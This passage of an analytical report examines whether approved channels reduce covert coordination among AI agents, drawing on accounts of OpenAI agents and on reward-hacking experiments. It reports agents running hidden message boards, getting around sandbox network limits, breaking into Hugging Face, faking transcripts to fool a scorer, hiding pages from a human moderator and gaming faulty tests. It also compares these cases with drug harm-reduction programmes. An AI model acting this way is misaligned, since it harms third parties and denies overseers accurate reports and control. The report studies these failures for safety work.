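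OpenAI says this rebuild cleared the board as a "side effect". Some employees had seen the board, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know it existed. After a conference talk, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, had instead reported that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down.

The rebuild is a poor test of what happens when a developer closes a channel, because OpenAI was not trying to stop the messages and gave the agents nothing to use instead. OpenAI preserved the old copy's storage, so it may still be able to count the messages that the rebuild removed.

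### The second board and the attack on Hugging Face

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The main one, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough budget to run for days.

The first agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were using Artifactory as a message board again. They no longer had the shared login, and they now wrote their messages into folder names.

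The agent that founded the main board first discovered that it could create folders. It posted a request for ideas only about seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible. It did not know about the older, smaller board, so at least two agents came up with the idea of a board independently.

But most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was open. The rebuild erased the messages but not anything the model had learned from using them. A return rate calculated from this episode would therefore reflect both a need that OpenAI had left unmet and a habit formed in training.

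Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents sent the 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. The researchers found that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

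The attack began with passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. On 10 July, an agent found some that worked for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a server. Within 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

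The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

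An approved channel on which staff answered questions might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if staff had revealed that the scorer did not check how agents got their flags. The agents would then have had no reason to attack, but they would all have known how to cheat.

### What the agents wanted from the board

Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, though only 198 of the 898 tasks were unsolved. This is still the clearest sign that agents came to the board because they were stuck. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

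The number of impossible tasks may have been even higher. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer did not check which method a model used, so models may have passed some of these tasks by cheating, and OpenAI would then have counted them as solved.

Being stuck may not fully explain why agents used the board, because hard tasks also keep them busy for longer. OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. An agent that spends days in a sandbox has more time to stumble on a board. If time matters most, shorter runs might reduce hidden communication as much as an approved channel would.

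In the board's early hours, most messages were about solving tasks in the intended way, and questions and requests were very common on the first evening. So there was some demand for honest help, but it dominated for little more than a day, and by 10 July most of the board's activity was cheating. Some cheating was present even early on, as an agent posted its idea for calculating the flags within an hour of the board's founding.

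The agents also put up with a very awkward channel, so inconvenience alone does not seem to deter agents for long. Folder names are short, so agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The list of messages grew so long that some agents set up personal mailboxes. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, and agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

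Unmet need explains less of the agents' behaviour once the board was busy. Many agents spent time on group projects that did nothing for their own tasks. Some risked or ended their own runs to collect information about the scorer for others. Agents acting as recruiters sought out those with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give it up, then agreed after others urged it to "sacrifice". Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 25 acted at least partly on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 acted to help their peers or the group.

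The board thus created some of its own traffic. Agents came for help and stayed for projects that existed only because of the board. An approved board that led to similar projects would add to the total, since agents would not have sent those messages without a board. It is hard to say how many of the 70,000 messages fall into this group, because a single message could serve both an agent's own task and a group project.

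The agents could also restrain one another. One agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and asked the board for consent to email a researcher requesting access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. On an approved board, a staff member could have posted that objection, although the agents might have trusted staff less than they trusted one another.

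None of the agents tried to alert a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered it. One agent reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Another thought that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. The agents may have had little desire to report anything, or they may rarely have considered it because they had no way to do it. Only experiments that give agents a reporting tool can distinguish between these explanations.

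OpenAI has some evidence that being stuck does not inevitably lead to misconduct. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, even though those instructions do not make impossible tasks solvable. However, the test measured break-ins, and the effect on messages between agents could be much smaller.

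### Whom the agents were hiding from

Most of the agents' behaviour suggests that they were not trying to hide anything from people. They wrote their messages in readable English shorthand. About 87% of the entries on the board look like gibberish because they are pieces of files that agents encoded to fit into folder names. Investigators decoded 4,489 files, of which only 28 were in a format that the encryption program OpenSSL produces.

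Agents faked the recorded text or output of a command in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, usually as a small experiment. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated target was the automated scorer. The agents wrote openly about these plans in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read.

The agents might therefore have accepted staff as readers, but an approved channel of this size would also need automated monitoring. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, such as a scanner that rejected files containing passwords. They usually focused only on whatever was blocking their next step, so they might have left alone a monitor that only recorded messages but tried to get around one that blocked them.

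An agent can have reasons to withhold information even from an unmonitored board. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had finished using it, because other agents might rush to use the method and the weakness it exploited might then disappear. This worry would be stronger on an approved board, where the developer could read about the weakness and fix it.

Agents also made a few attempts to mislead people outside OpenAI. For instance, one that had got into Hugging Face's private code labelled a malicious change as temporary network diagnostics. More such cases may have escaped notice. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

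### A habit from training

The agents may also have searched for others out of habit. OpenAI's explanation, described earlier, is that training with the official collaboration tool taught its models that working together helps, and they generalised this to tasks where the tool was switched off.

Training could then strengthen the habit. Suppose an agent cannot answer question 19 of a test, and finds a shared page where another agent has posted the answer to question 12 and asked for help with others. If it posts a request, gets its answer and earns a higher score, training reinforces everything that led to the score, including the search for other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for both persistence and collaboration. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, so the behaviour was not confined to the experimental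 model.

In the training run where serious cases rose sharply, the harm grew even though the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed flat. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 5 of every 100 unauthorised messages were serious at the start of the run and 20 at the end. With the earlier weights of 1 for an ordinary message and 20 for a serious one, the harm per 100 messages rises from 195 to 480.

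This finding supports the view that approved channels add to hidden coordination. If authorised collaboration replaced unauthorised collaboration, unauthorised messages should have become rarer as the models gained experience with the tool. They did not, and the worst kind became more common.

The support is limited, however, because OpenAI enables the tool for only some tasks. Agents on the other tasks had no approved channel to switch to, so the flat rate is weak evidence of what they would have done with one. The finding is relevant to whether agents that learn teamwork on some tasks carry it over to tasks they should do alone. An approved board could encourage that and still draw messages away from a hidden channel on the same task, which is a separate question.

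The rise in serious cases could instead be due to the first Artifactory board, which was open for more than seven weeks while OpenAI was training the model. Agents that got help there could earn higher scores, so the model may have learned the same habit from the unapproved board as from the approved tool. OpenAI's account is consistent with both explanations, since the tool could have started the habit and the board could have made it worse.

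If the tool is the main cause, developers should change how they teach teamwork. If the board is the main cause, they should find and close such boards sooner, and the objection to leaving a readable hidden channel open during training becomes stronger.

### The German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by four researchers, made the wiki case public on 4 September. The agents had signed their roughly 18,000 posts on DseWiki with about 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

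The agents had limited time to answer a set of questions, usually five, by looking up information on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then very little time for each remaining question. An agent that could get the answers from others in advance would have had a large advantage. OpenAI had let the agents read websites but not write to them, and the agents found a way around this restriction.

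The agents' first successful post, on 24 May, began a series of lists of useful links. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that a human moderator cleaned up the posts on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and the agents began to write to one another directly and share answers. On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around some of the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

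Some of the account is inference. The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents largely because the agents described themselves that way. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the attribution on 5 September. The researchers also infer that OpenAI discovered the board and stopped the agents, because visitors from internet addresses linked to the company first came to the wiki on 21 June, the day before the posts ceased. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers believe that these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

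Unmet need seems a weaker explanation here than on Artifactory. There is no sign that the questions were impossible, and the agents may only have wanted a better score than they could get alone. For the first three weeks they mostly posted links, which they could have kept in an approved notebook. After that they wanted one another's answers, which no developer running a fair test would let them share.

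In both cases, the agents began by leaving modest notes and turned to organised cheating once many of them had found one another. If that order is typical, an approved place for notes would help most before the agents meet, and a channel that OpenAI opened on 16 June would have come too late. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since OpenAI had trained both sets of agents.

The behavior of OpenAI's agents on the wiki also casts some doubt on the impression that they were not trying to evade people. They backed up their messages to protect them from a human moderator, and some impersonated the site's moderators. Without seeing their reasoning, it is impossible to tell whether they thought of the moderator as a person to outwit or only as the reason pages kept disappearing.

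The Artifactory board was already six weeks old when agents there began explicitly sharing a break-in technique on 26 June, four days after the wiki fell quiet. Its users were also working on different tasks from the wiki agents, so the timing alone doesn't show that activity moved from the wiki to Artifactory. If OpenAI ended the wiki agents' runs, as collusion.wiki suspects, none of them could have moved. A return rate is meaningful only if the agents keep running after they lose the channel.

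### The missing comparison

OpenAI never gave a group of these agents an approved board for the same tasks, so neither case shows whether one would have replaced the hidden boards. The attack period gives a fairly good estimate of H0, the hidden activity without an approved channel, at more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unapproved communication on Artifactory during that time, and Wijk and colleagues found only a little elsewhere. We have no figure for V, the traffic an approved board would have attracted, or for H1, the hidden traffic that would have remained.

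Even with those figures, the result could depend on what an evaluator counts. The 70,000 messages and files took up about 1.1 million entries because agents had to cut files into pieces. On an approved board, each file would be a single attachment. If the agents moved only their files to the approved board, an evaluator counting entries would see a sharp drop in hidden activity, even if every conversation about cheating stayed on the old board.

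The evidence from July does not show what an approved board would have changed. The agents might have posted the first evening's requests for help there, leaving the cheating projects with too few participants to make progress. Or they might have met on the approved board hours earlier than they did, and then set up a hidden board for whatever they did not want the scorer to see. OpenAI's training records could help answer this a little, since some tasks came with the collaboration tool and others did not. But the agents on Artifactory were looking for strangers, and that tool cannot reach strangers.

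## Whether agents take an approved way out when one is offered

OpenAI's agents hardly ever considered telling a person that their tasks were impossible, but they had no tool for doing so. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the patterns behind the attack on Hugging Face. Gomez's experiment of August 2026 provided such an exit, a reporting tool, and its results are detailed enough to calculate a displacement rate.

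### Four versions of the same faulty tasks

Gomez chose nine programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. One problem has many correct answers, but its checker accepted only the answer in its own file. That answer included the number 20250126, the date of the contest the problem came from. A program written to solve the problem would not produce that number, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

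A run counted as reward hacking if the agent wrote expected answers directly into its code or edited the test files. An AI judge read the final code, and a separate check detected any change to the test files.

The agents worked under four conditions: with an escalation channel and a promise that a person would review any report, with a written policy against reward hacking, with both the channel and the policy, or with neither. Eight models from five developers attempted each problem five times under each condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition.

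| Condition | Runs with a hack | Share of runs | Odds ratio against neither (95% interval) | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% | – | no tool |
| Channel alone | 54 | 15.0% | 2.1 (1.4–3.3) | 59 |
| Policy alone | 35 | 9.7% | 4.1 (2.5–6.7) | no tool |
| Both | 19 | 5.3% | 9.2 (5.0–16.8) | 95 |

The odds of hacking are the number of runs with a hack divided by the number without one. There was one hack for about every three clean runs with neither measure and one for about every 18 with both, so the odds fell by a factor of 5.5. Gomez's figure of 9.2 is higher because it compares the odds for the same model on the same problem, and models and problems differed a lot. Hacking was about four and a half times as common without the measures, not nine times.

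Agents solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, according to checkers that Gomez rebuilt, so they did not avoid hacking by giving up.

The results apply to models prone to hacking, because Gomez screened 14 models and dropped six that hacked in fewer than 8% of baseline runs. Those six might well have filed reports too, but they had few hacks to replace, so their displacement rate would probably have been low. The screening runs also served as the baseline, which may slightly exaggerate the fall in hacking for models that barely passed the threshold.

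### About one hack fewer for every two reports

To apply the displacement rate here, hacks take the place of hidden activity and reports take the place of activity on the approved channel. With the channel alone, hacking fell by 8.6 percentage points and agents filed reports in 16.4% of runs. In whole runs, that is 31 fewer hacks for 59 reports:

d = (85 − 54) / 59 ≈ 0.53

So roughly half of the reports replaced a hack, and the other half were additional. This is an average, and no one can tell which reports belong to which half. A rough calculation that treats the runs as independent and the number of reports as fixed puts the share that replaced a hack between about 0.2 and 0.9.

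The rate depends on what counts as a hack. In 30 of the 85 baseline hacks and 16 of the 54 with the channel, the agent edited the test files but also submitted a correct solution. Without these cases, hacks fall from 55 at baseline to 38 with the channel, and d is only 0.29. One reason to count them anyway is that agents edited test files in 95 runs across the four conditions and admitted it in their submitted answers in only three.

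The rate is lower when the channel is added to the policy. Hacks fell from 35 to 19 while agents filed 95 reports, so d is about 0.17. Because the policy had already removed most of the hacking, d could not have exceeded 0.37 even if the channel had eliminated the rest. Proportionally, the channel did slightly better alongside the policy, cutting hacks by 46%, compared with 36% when it was the only measure.

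Even 0.17 may be too high, because six of the 16 hacks that disappeared were by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which filed no reports when it had both measures. Something other than reporting must have changed its behaviour. One possible cause is the prompt. Agents with only the policy were told to leave a task unfinished if it conflicted with the policy, while those with both measures were told to escalate.

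### Why agents that report rarely hack

Of the 154 reports in the two conditions with a channel, 152 (98.7%) came from runs without any hacking. Gomez takes this as a sign that the channel redirects agents, but the share could be this high even if the channel had no effect on hacking. For example, if 85 agents had hacked as before and 59 of the 275 agents that would have behaved honestly anyway had filed a report, 100% of the reports would have come from honest runs, and the displacement rate would have been zero.

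The comparison with the baseline shows displacement because the agents did not choose whether to have a channel. Gomez ran every model on every problem equally often with and without it, so differences between models or problems cannot explain the fall in hacking. Random assignment would serve the same purpose. If Gomez had given all agents the channel and compared those that used it with those that did not, the users might have hacked less only because they were more honest to begin with.

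The two exceptions were both runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem. It wrote the expected answer into its code and filed a report as well. The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Hacks with neither | Hacks with channel alone | Reports with channel alone | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
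| Grok 4.5 | 17 | 5 | 15 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 19 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 8 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 13 | 4 | −0.5 |

Each count of hacks is out of 45 runs, so the increases for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash could easily be due to chance. But Gemini 3.5 Flash also hacked more often with the policy alone (14 runs), and with both measures it did only a little better than its baseline (8 runs). Grok 4.5 accounts for 12 of the 31 hacks that disappeared under the channel alone. With both measures, all the models except the two from Google stopped hacking entirely.

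### The tool and the words around it

Besides adding a tool, Gomez described escalating in the prompt as "always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of having an alternative from the effect of being told to prefer it.

In a fifth condition, agents had no channel or policy document, only a short instruction in the prompt to avoid reward hacking. They hacked in 61 of 360 runs, compared with 54 for agents with the channel. Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled its hacking under the short instruction, from 11 runs to 22. The other seven models together hacked in 39 runs with the instruction and 41 with the channel. Much of the 0.53 may therefore come from telling agents not to cheat, which a developer could do without offering a channel.

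Researchers could help settle this by running one version with a neutral description of the tool and another in which agents read the same advice but have no tool to act on it.

Gomez also warns that agents do not necessarily use a channel just because it is available. Agents in every condition could have described the faulty checker in their submitted answers. They raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but did so in their answers in only 213. With the channel alone, agents made a report in 16.4% of runs. Adding the policy raised that share to 26.4%.

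Reports can be useful even when they don't replace a hack. All but one of the 154 reports correctly identified the fault. In the two conditions with a channel, a developer would have learned of the real fault in 38.2% of runs by monitoring the agents' reasoning, and in 48.3% by also reading the reports. The displacement rate doesn't include the benefit of repairing such faults, because Gomez kept the checkers broken throughout.

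### Other experiments with an exit

Gomez found a larger effect in 2025, in a scenario that gives a model the chance to blackmail an executive. Across ten models, an escalation channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. That is a 97% reduction, but calculating a displacement rate would also require the number of reports.

Repeating this test with current models may be difficult. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used published scenarios of blackmail and corporate espionage to test a different safety measure. None of the 48 responses included the harmful action, even without the measure, so the measure had nothing to reduce. New tests will need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

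*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the closest independent test of giving agents a way out of faulty coding tasks, and it predates Gomez's. The researchers altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct solution could pass, then let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human. On 349 tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced cheating by two OpenAI models, GPT-5 (from 54% to 9%) and o3 (from 49% to 12%), but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

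This result is some evidence that offering a way out reduces cheating, because Zhong and colleagues had already told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, and GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks. But without the flag, agents had to keep working after each failed submission, so part of the reduction may come from letting them quit early. An agent that raised the flag also could no longer cheat, whereas Gomez's agents could file a report and carry on.

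*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that Zhong and colleagues did not record how often agents took the exit, so an exact displacement rate cannot be calculated, but a minimum can. GPT-5 can have flagged at most the 91% of tasks on which it did not cheat, so the 45-point fall in cheating implies a rate of at least 0.49. For o3 the minimum is 0.42. Both minimums are close to Gomez's 0.53, but the true rates could be higher.

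Agents can also take a way out without reporting anything. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave single agents software repairs with a contradictory test that they were forbidden to change. When the instructions did not say how to end an impossible task, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all six usable runs. When the instructions said to stop on finding a flawed test, it escalated in none of seven. It left the test unchanged under both sets of instructions. A developer who counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that the agents told to stop had ignored the exit.

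### From reporting a fault to talking to peers

Gomez's agents worked alone, so they had no hidden channel to give up. Their reports replaced hacks. Hidden messages may be harder to replace, because an agent could report its task and still have a use for the files and methods that others were sharing on a board like OpenAI's.

However, an approved way out could prevent a lot of coordination if agents took it before looking for peers. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main board posted an average of about 58 messages and files each. If one of them had reported its impossible task and stopped, that report might have replaced about 58 hidden posts, a displacement rate far above any in Gomez's experiment.

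This depends on the agent stopping. Gomez's tool replied to each report with a note that no further attempts were needed. An agent that gets no such reply and has days of computing budget left may keep searching. A report that no one reads also leaves the fault in place, which could have happened in Google DeepMind's experiment, where nobody monitored the complaints tool.

Zhang also tested teams of three agents that had both a message board and the option to escalate to a human. In seven runs with a full set of tools, teams of three different models posted about 24 messages per run and escalated seven times in total. With more limited tools, they posted about 21 messages per run and escalated 15 times. Every team had both channels, so the experiment cannot show whether either one reduced the use of the other.

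The makeup of the team also mattered. Teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents never escalated the contradictory test. They escalated only ten times, all in one run and all about a broken editing tool. Groups of identical agents, which developers often use in tests, may therefore leave an approved way out unused.

Peers can also make an approved way out much less effective at preventing cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, and all of them could write "ABORT" and explain the problem. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, although they could still abort. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated.

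Seeing a teammate take the approved way out barely reduced cheating. When Vaid added an honest agent's abort note to the record in one experiment, 78 of 84 agents still copied another teammate's cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84 when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the teammate's cheat. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

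These findings point to a problem with offering agents a shared board and an exit together, because the board could spread a cheat faster than the exit draws agents away from cheating. But Vaid did not run the same teams without an exit, so cheating might have been more common without one. The model also makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

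Agents may report differently when they compete. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated markets in which agents could report one another for breaking rules, and any report removed its target. Half of the agents had been trained on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In two of the three simulations, these agents filed many false reports against rivals, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the third, agents shared a fishing ground, and their reports were mostly accurate, probably because they gained from stopping anyone who overfished.

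Gomez's agents had no rivals and reported faulty tests, so they had little to gain from lying. If agents in a group can also report one another, an operator will have to verify the reports before using them to calculate a displacement rate. Ye and Steinhardt found that the system resisted abuse better when it tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily.

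## Harm reduction: whether supervised or legal supply replaces the illicit kind

Gomez gave agents a permitted alternative to cheating without making cheating harder. Governments have long tried something similar with people, under the name of harm reduction. Ontario's auditor, quoted by the province's Standing Committee on Public Accounts, describes it as reducing the harms of drug use "without necessarily requiring people who use substances to abstain or stop using".

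Harm reduction is the usual model for the displacement argument because both start from an activity that bans have failed to end, and some harm reduction policies try to move that activity to a place where someone can watch and step in. Supervised drug consumption sites do this directly, while legal markets for cannabis and gambling do it by offering a licensed supplier. The equivalent of covert coordination here is unsupervised or unlicensed activity, some of which is in plain view. A person who injects in an alley is visible to anyone who walks past, much as the messages on the German wiki were visible to anyone who visited the page.

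### Vancouver's supervised injecting site

Insite, a supervised injection site in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, opened in September 2003 as the first of its kind in North America. Visitors inject drugs they have bought elsewhere, while health workers watch and treat any overdose with oxygen or naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. *Methodology for evaluating Insite* (Wood, Kerr and colleagues, 2004) describes how evaluators counted signs of public injecting in the ten surrounding blocks. They walked the same route at fixed times, three times a week, for six weeks before the opening and twelve weeks after. *Reduction in overdose mortality* (Marshall, Milloy and colleagues, 2011) compares overdose deaths near the site with those in the rest of the city, using coroners' records from 2001 to 2005.

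| Measure | Before opening | After opening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People injecting in public, per daily count | 4.3 | 2.4 | −44% |
| Discarded syringes, per daily count | 11.5 | 5.4 | −53% |
| Suspected drug dealers, per daily count | 45.2 | 40.7 | −10% (not significant) |
| Overdose deaths within 500 m, per 100,000 people a year | 253.8 | 165.1 | −35% |
| Overdose deaths in the rest of the city, per 100,000 people a year | 7.6 | 6.9 | −9% (not significant) |

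The street counts suggest that the site replaced some public injecting. Fewer people injected in public on days when more people used the site, and the fall remained after the evaluators allowed for rainfall and police patrols. The number of dealers hardly changed, so the drug market had probably not just moved to another neighbourhood. But the evaluators had no comparison area, and twelve weeks is a short time.

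The result for deaths is less certain. It is based on 56 deaths near the site before the opening and 33 after, and the 95% interval runs from no fall to a 58% fall. The population near the site also grew over the period. If the number of people at risk had stayed the same, the fall would be 30% and no longer statistically significant.

The site was also very small, with 12 seats in a neighbourhood where around 5,000 people injected drugs. It was practically full within two months, at about 500 injections a day. Only about 5% of injections in the neighbourhood were supervised in those years, according to Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*. Supervising 5% of injections seems unlikely to prevent 35% of deaths, unless the site attracted the people at greatest risk or changed how they injected elsewhere.

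The displacement rate, d, can be roughly estimated from these figures. *Impact of a medically supervised safer injection facility* (Kerr, Stoltz and colleagues, 2006) compared how often 871 drug users in Vancouver relapsed or quit before and after the facility opened. Marshall and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such sites do not increase injecting. If the total number of injections stayed the same, each supervised injection replaced an unsupervised one, so d = 1. But unsupervised injecting would then have fallen by only 5%.

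Public injecting fell much more than that, probably because the site mainly attracted people who had nowhere private to go. The site could do little for people who inject alone at home, and Garipy and colleagues note that most fatal overdoses happen in homes when people use drugs alone. An approved channel for agents might have the same limits. Even if every message on it replaced a hidden one, most hidden activity, including the most dangerous, could continue.

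### Later sites, and what followed when some closed

The evidence from later sites is mixed. Garipy and colleagues reviewed six studies published since 2016, all from Canada. Two compared areas with and without sites across a whole province, and neither found a significant effect on overdose deaths. A study without a control group found about six fewer deaths a month in Edmonton after sites opened, but no change in Red Deer or Lethbridge.

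The lack of a province-wide effect may again be due to low volume, since supervised sites in Ontario cover less than 1% of the drug use that carries a risk of overdose. Supervision seems to work very well for the few people it reaches. Staff at Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, with no reported deaths on site.

In April 2025 Ontario forced nine supervised consumption sites to close because they were near schools or daycare centres. Some homeless people resettled near the remaining sites, according to 105.9 The Region's *Toronto community services face ‘absolute fallout’ of consumption site closures* (2025). A network of ten drop-in centres in Toronto said overdoses on its premises had risen by nearly 300%, while the city's paramedics were responding to fewer overdose calls. Global News' *Toronto reports more visible drug use after supervised injection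 sites closed down* (2025) reports that calls to clear up used syringes rose by only about 5%, from 731 to 766. Some of the drug use therefore seems to have moved to places where staff could still see it, but nobody has measured how much.

Later province-wide figures are mixed. 105.9 The Region's *As clock ticks down for Ontario consumption sites* (2026) reports that paramedics treated 604 suspected overdoses in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,024 in the third. But suspected overdose deaths fell from 703 in the first quarter of 2025 to 648 in the first quarter of 2026. Calls to paramedics can rise even if overdoses do not, because site staff used to treat many of them. Deaths had already been falling for several years, so the decline may have nothing to do with the closures.

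The drug supply changed too. In Waterloo Region, opioid-related paramedic calls rose from 438 in the first half of 2025 to 825 in the first half of 2026. Officials told CTV News that they could not identify a single cause but that illicit drugs were becoming more dangerous (*Opioid-related paramedic calls nearly double in Waterloo Region*, 2026).

Red Deer, a city in Alberta, lost its only overdose prevention site in March 2025. Ambulance crews responded to 263 opioid-related events in the following nine months, up from 124 in the same months of 2024, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (2026). But Day and colleagues (2026) followed 381 of the site's former clients and found no significant increase in such events.

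The Ontario Drug Policy Research Network criticised that study in its *Critical Appraisal of "Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure"* (2026). The study was so small that the researchers could have detected a change only if ambulance events had nearly doubled. Red Deer had also introduced a team that treated overdoses on the street, so some cases may never have entered the ambulance records. But the share of the city's overdose deaths involving carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, rose from 4% to 36% in a year, which could explain much of the increase in ambulance calls. Neither count shows where people went to use drugs, so a return rate cannot be calculated for Red Deer.

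### Legal cannabis and licensed gambling

A legal market replaces the illicit supplier as well as the setting, and it can serve far more people than a supervised site with 12 seats. Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018. Legal spending first exceeded illicit spending in the third quarter of 2020, according to the trade publication Business of Cannabis, which draws on Statistics Canada data. *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* (2025) estimates that legal sources received 78% of Canadians' cannabis spending in the year to September 2022, or C$5.23 billion of C$6.72 billion.

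Legal cannabis sales seem to have replaced some illicit sales and added some new ones. Illicit sales fell by 9.7% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2021, to C$0.74 billion, while total spending on cannabis grew, according to Statistics Canada figures reported by Business of Cannabis. A rising legal share alone would not show replacement, because it could mean only that new customers were buying legally while existing ones stayed with their dealers.

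Legal cannabis continued to replace illicit cannabis later, but probably at a low rate. Sales at unlicensed shops fell by 4.4% between March 2024 and March 2025, according to Ganjapreneur's *Cannabis industry contributed $9.1B to Canada's GDP during Q1 2025* (2025). Business of Cannabis reports that legal sales rose by around C$300 million, to C$5.5 billion, over roughly the same period. If illicit sales were still near C$1.5 billion, a 4.4% fall would be about C$66 million, which gives a displacement rate of about 0.2. This estimate is rough because illicit sales might have changed anyway, and because spending is a poor guide to quantity when prices are falling.

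Regulators of online gambling publish a similar measure, the *channelisation rate*. The Swedish government defines it as the share of turnover in the competitive market that goes to companies with a Swedish licence (Spelinspektionen, *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024*, 2025). Sweden set a target of 90% when it opened its market to licensed competitors in 2019. The rate was 86% in 2023, 85% in 2024 and 84% in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Online casino drags down Swedish gambling channelling rate* and SBC News' *Sweden channelisation rate falls to 84%* (2026).

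Unlicensed gambling can grow considerably even when the channelisation rate falls only slightly. Licensed commercial online operators in Sweden took in just over SEK 18 billion in 2025, up 3.3%, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish gambling revenue rose slightly in 2025*. If the channelisation rate applies to that revenue, unlicensed operators' takings rose by more than a tenth, from about SEK 3.1 billion to about SEK 3.4 billion. The rate also excludes websites where people bet with virtual items from computer games, which received 35% of all visits to unlicensed sites in 2025.

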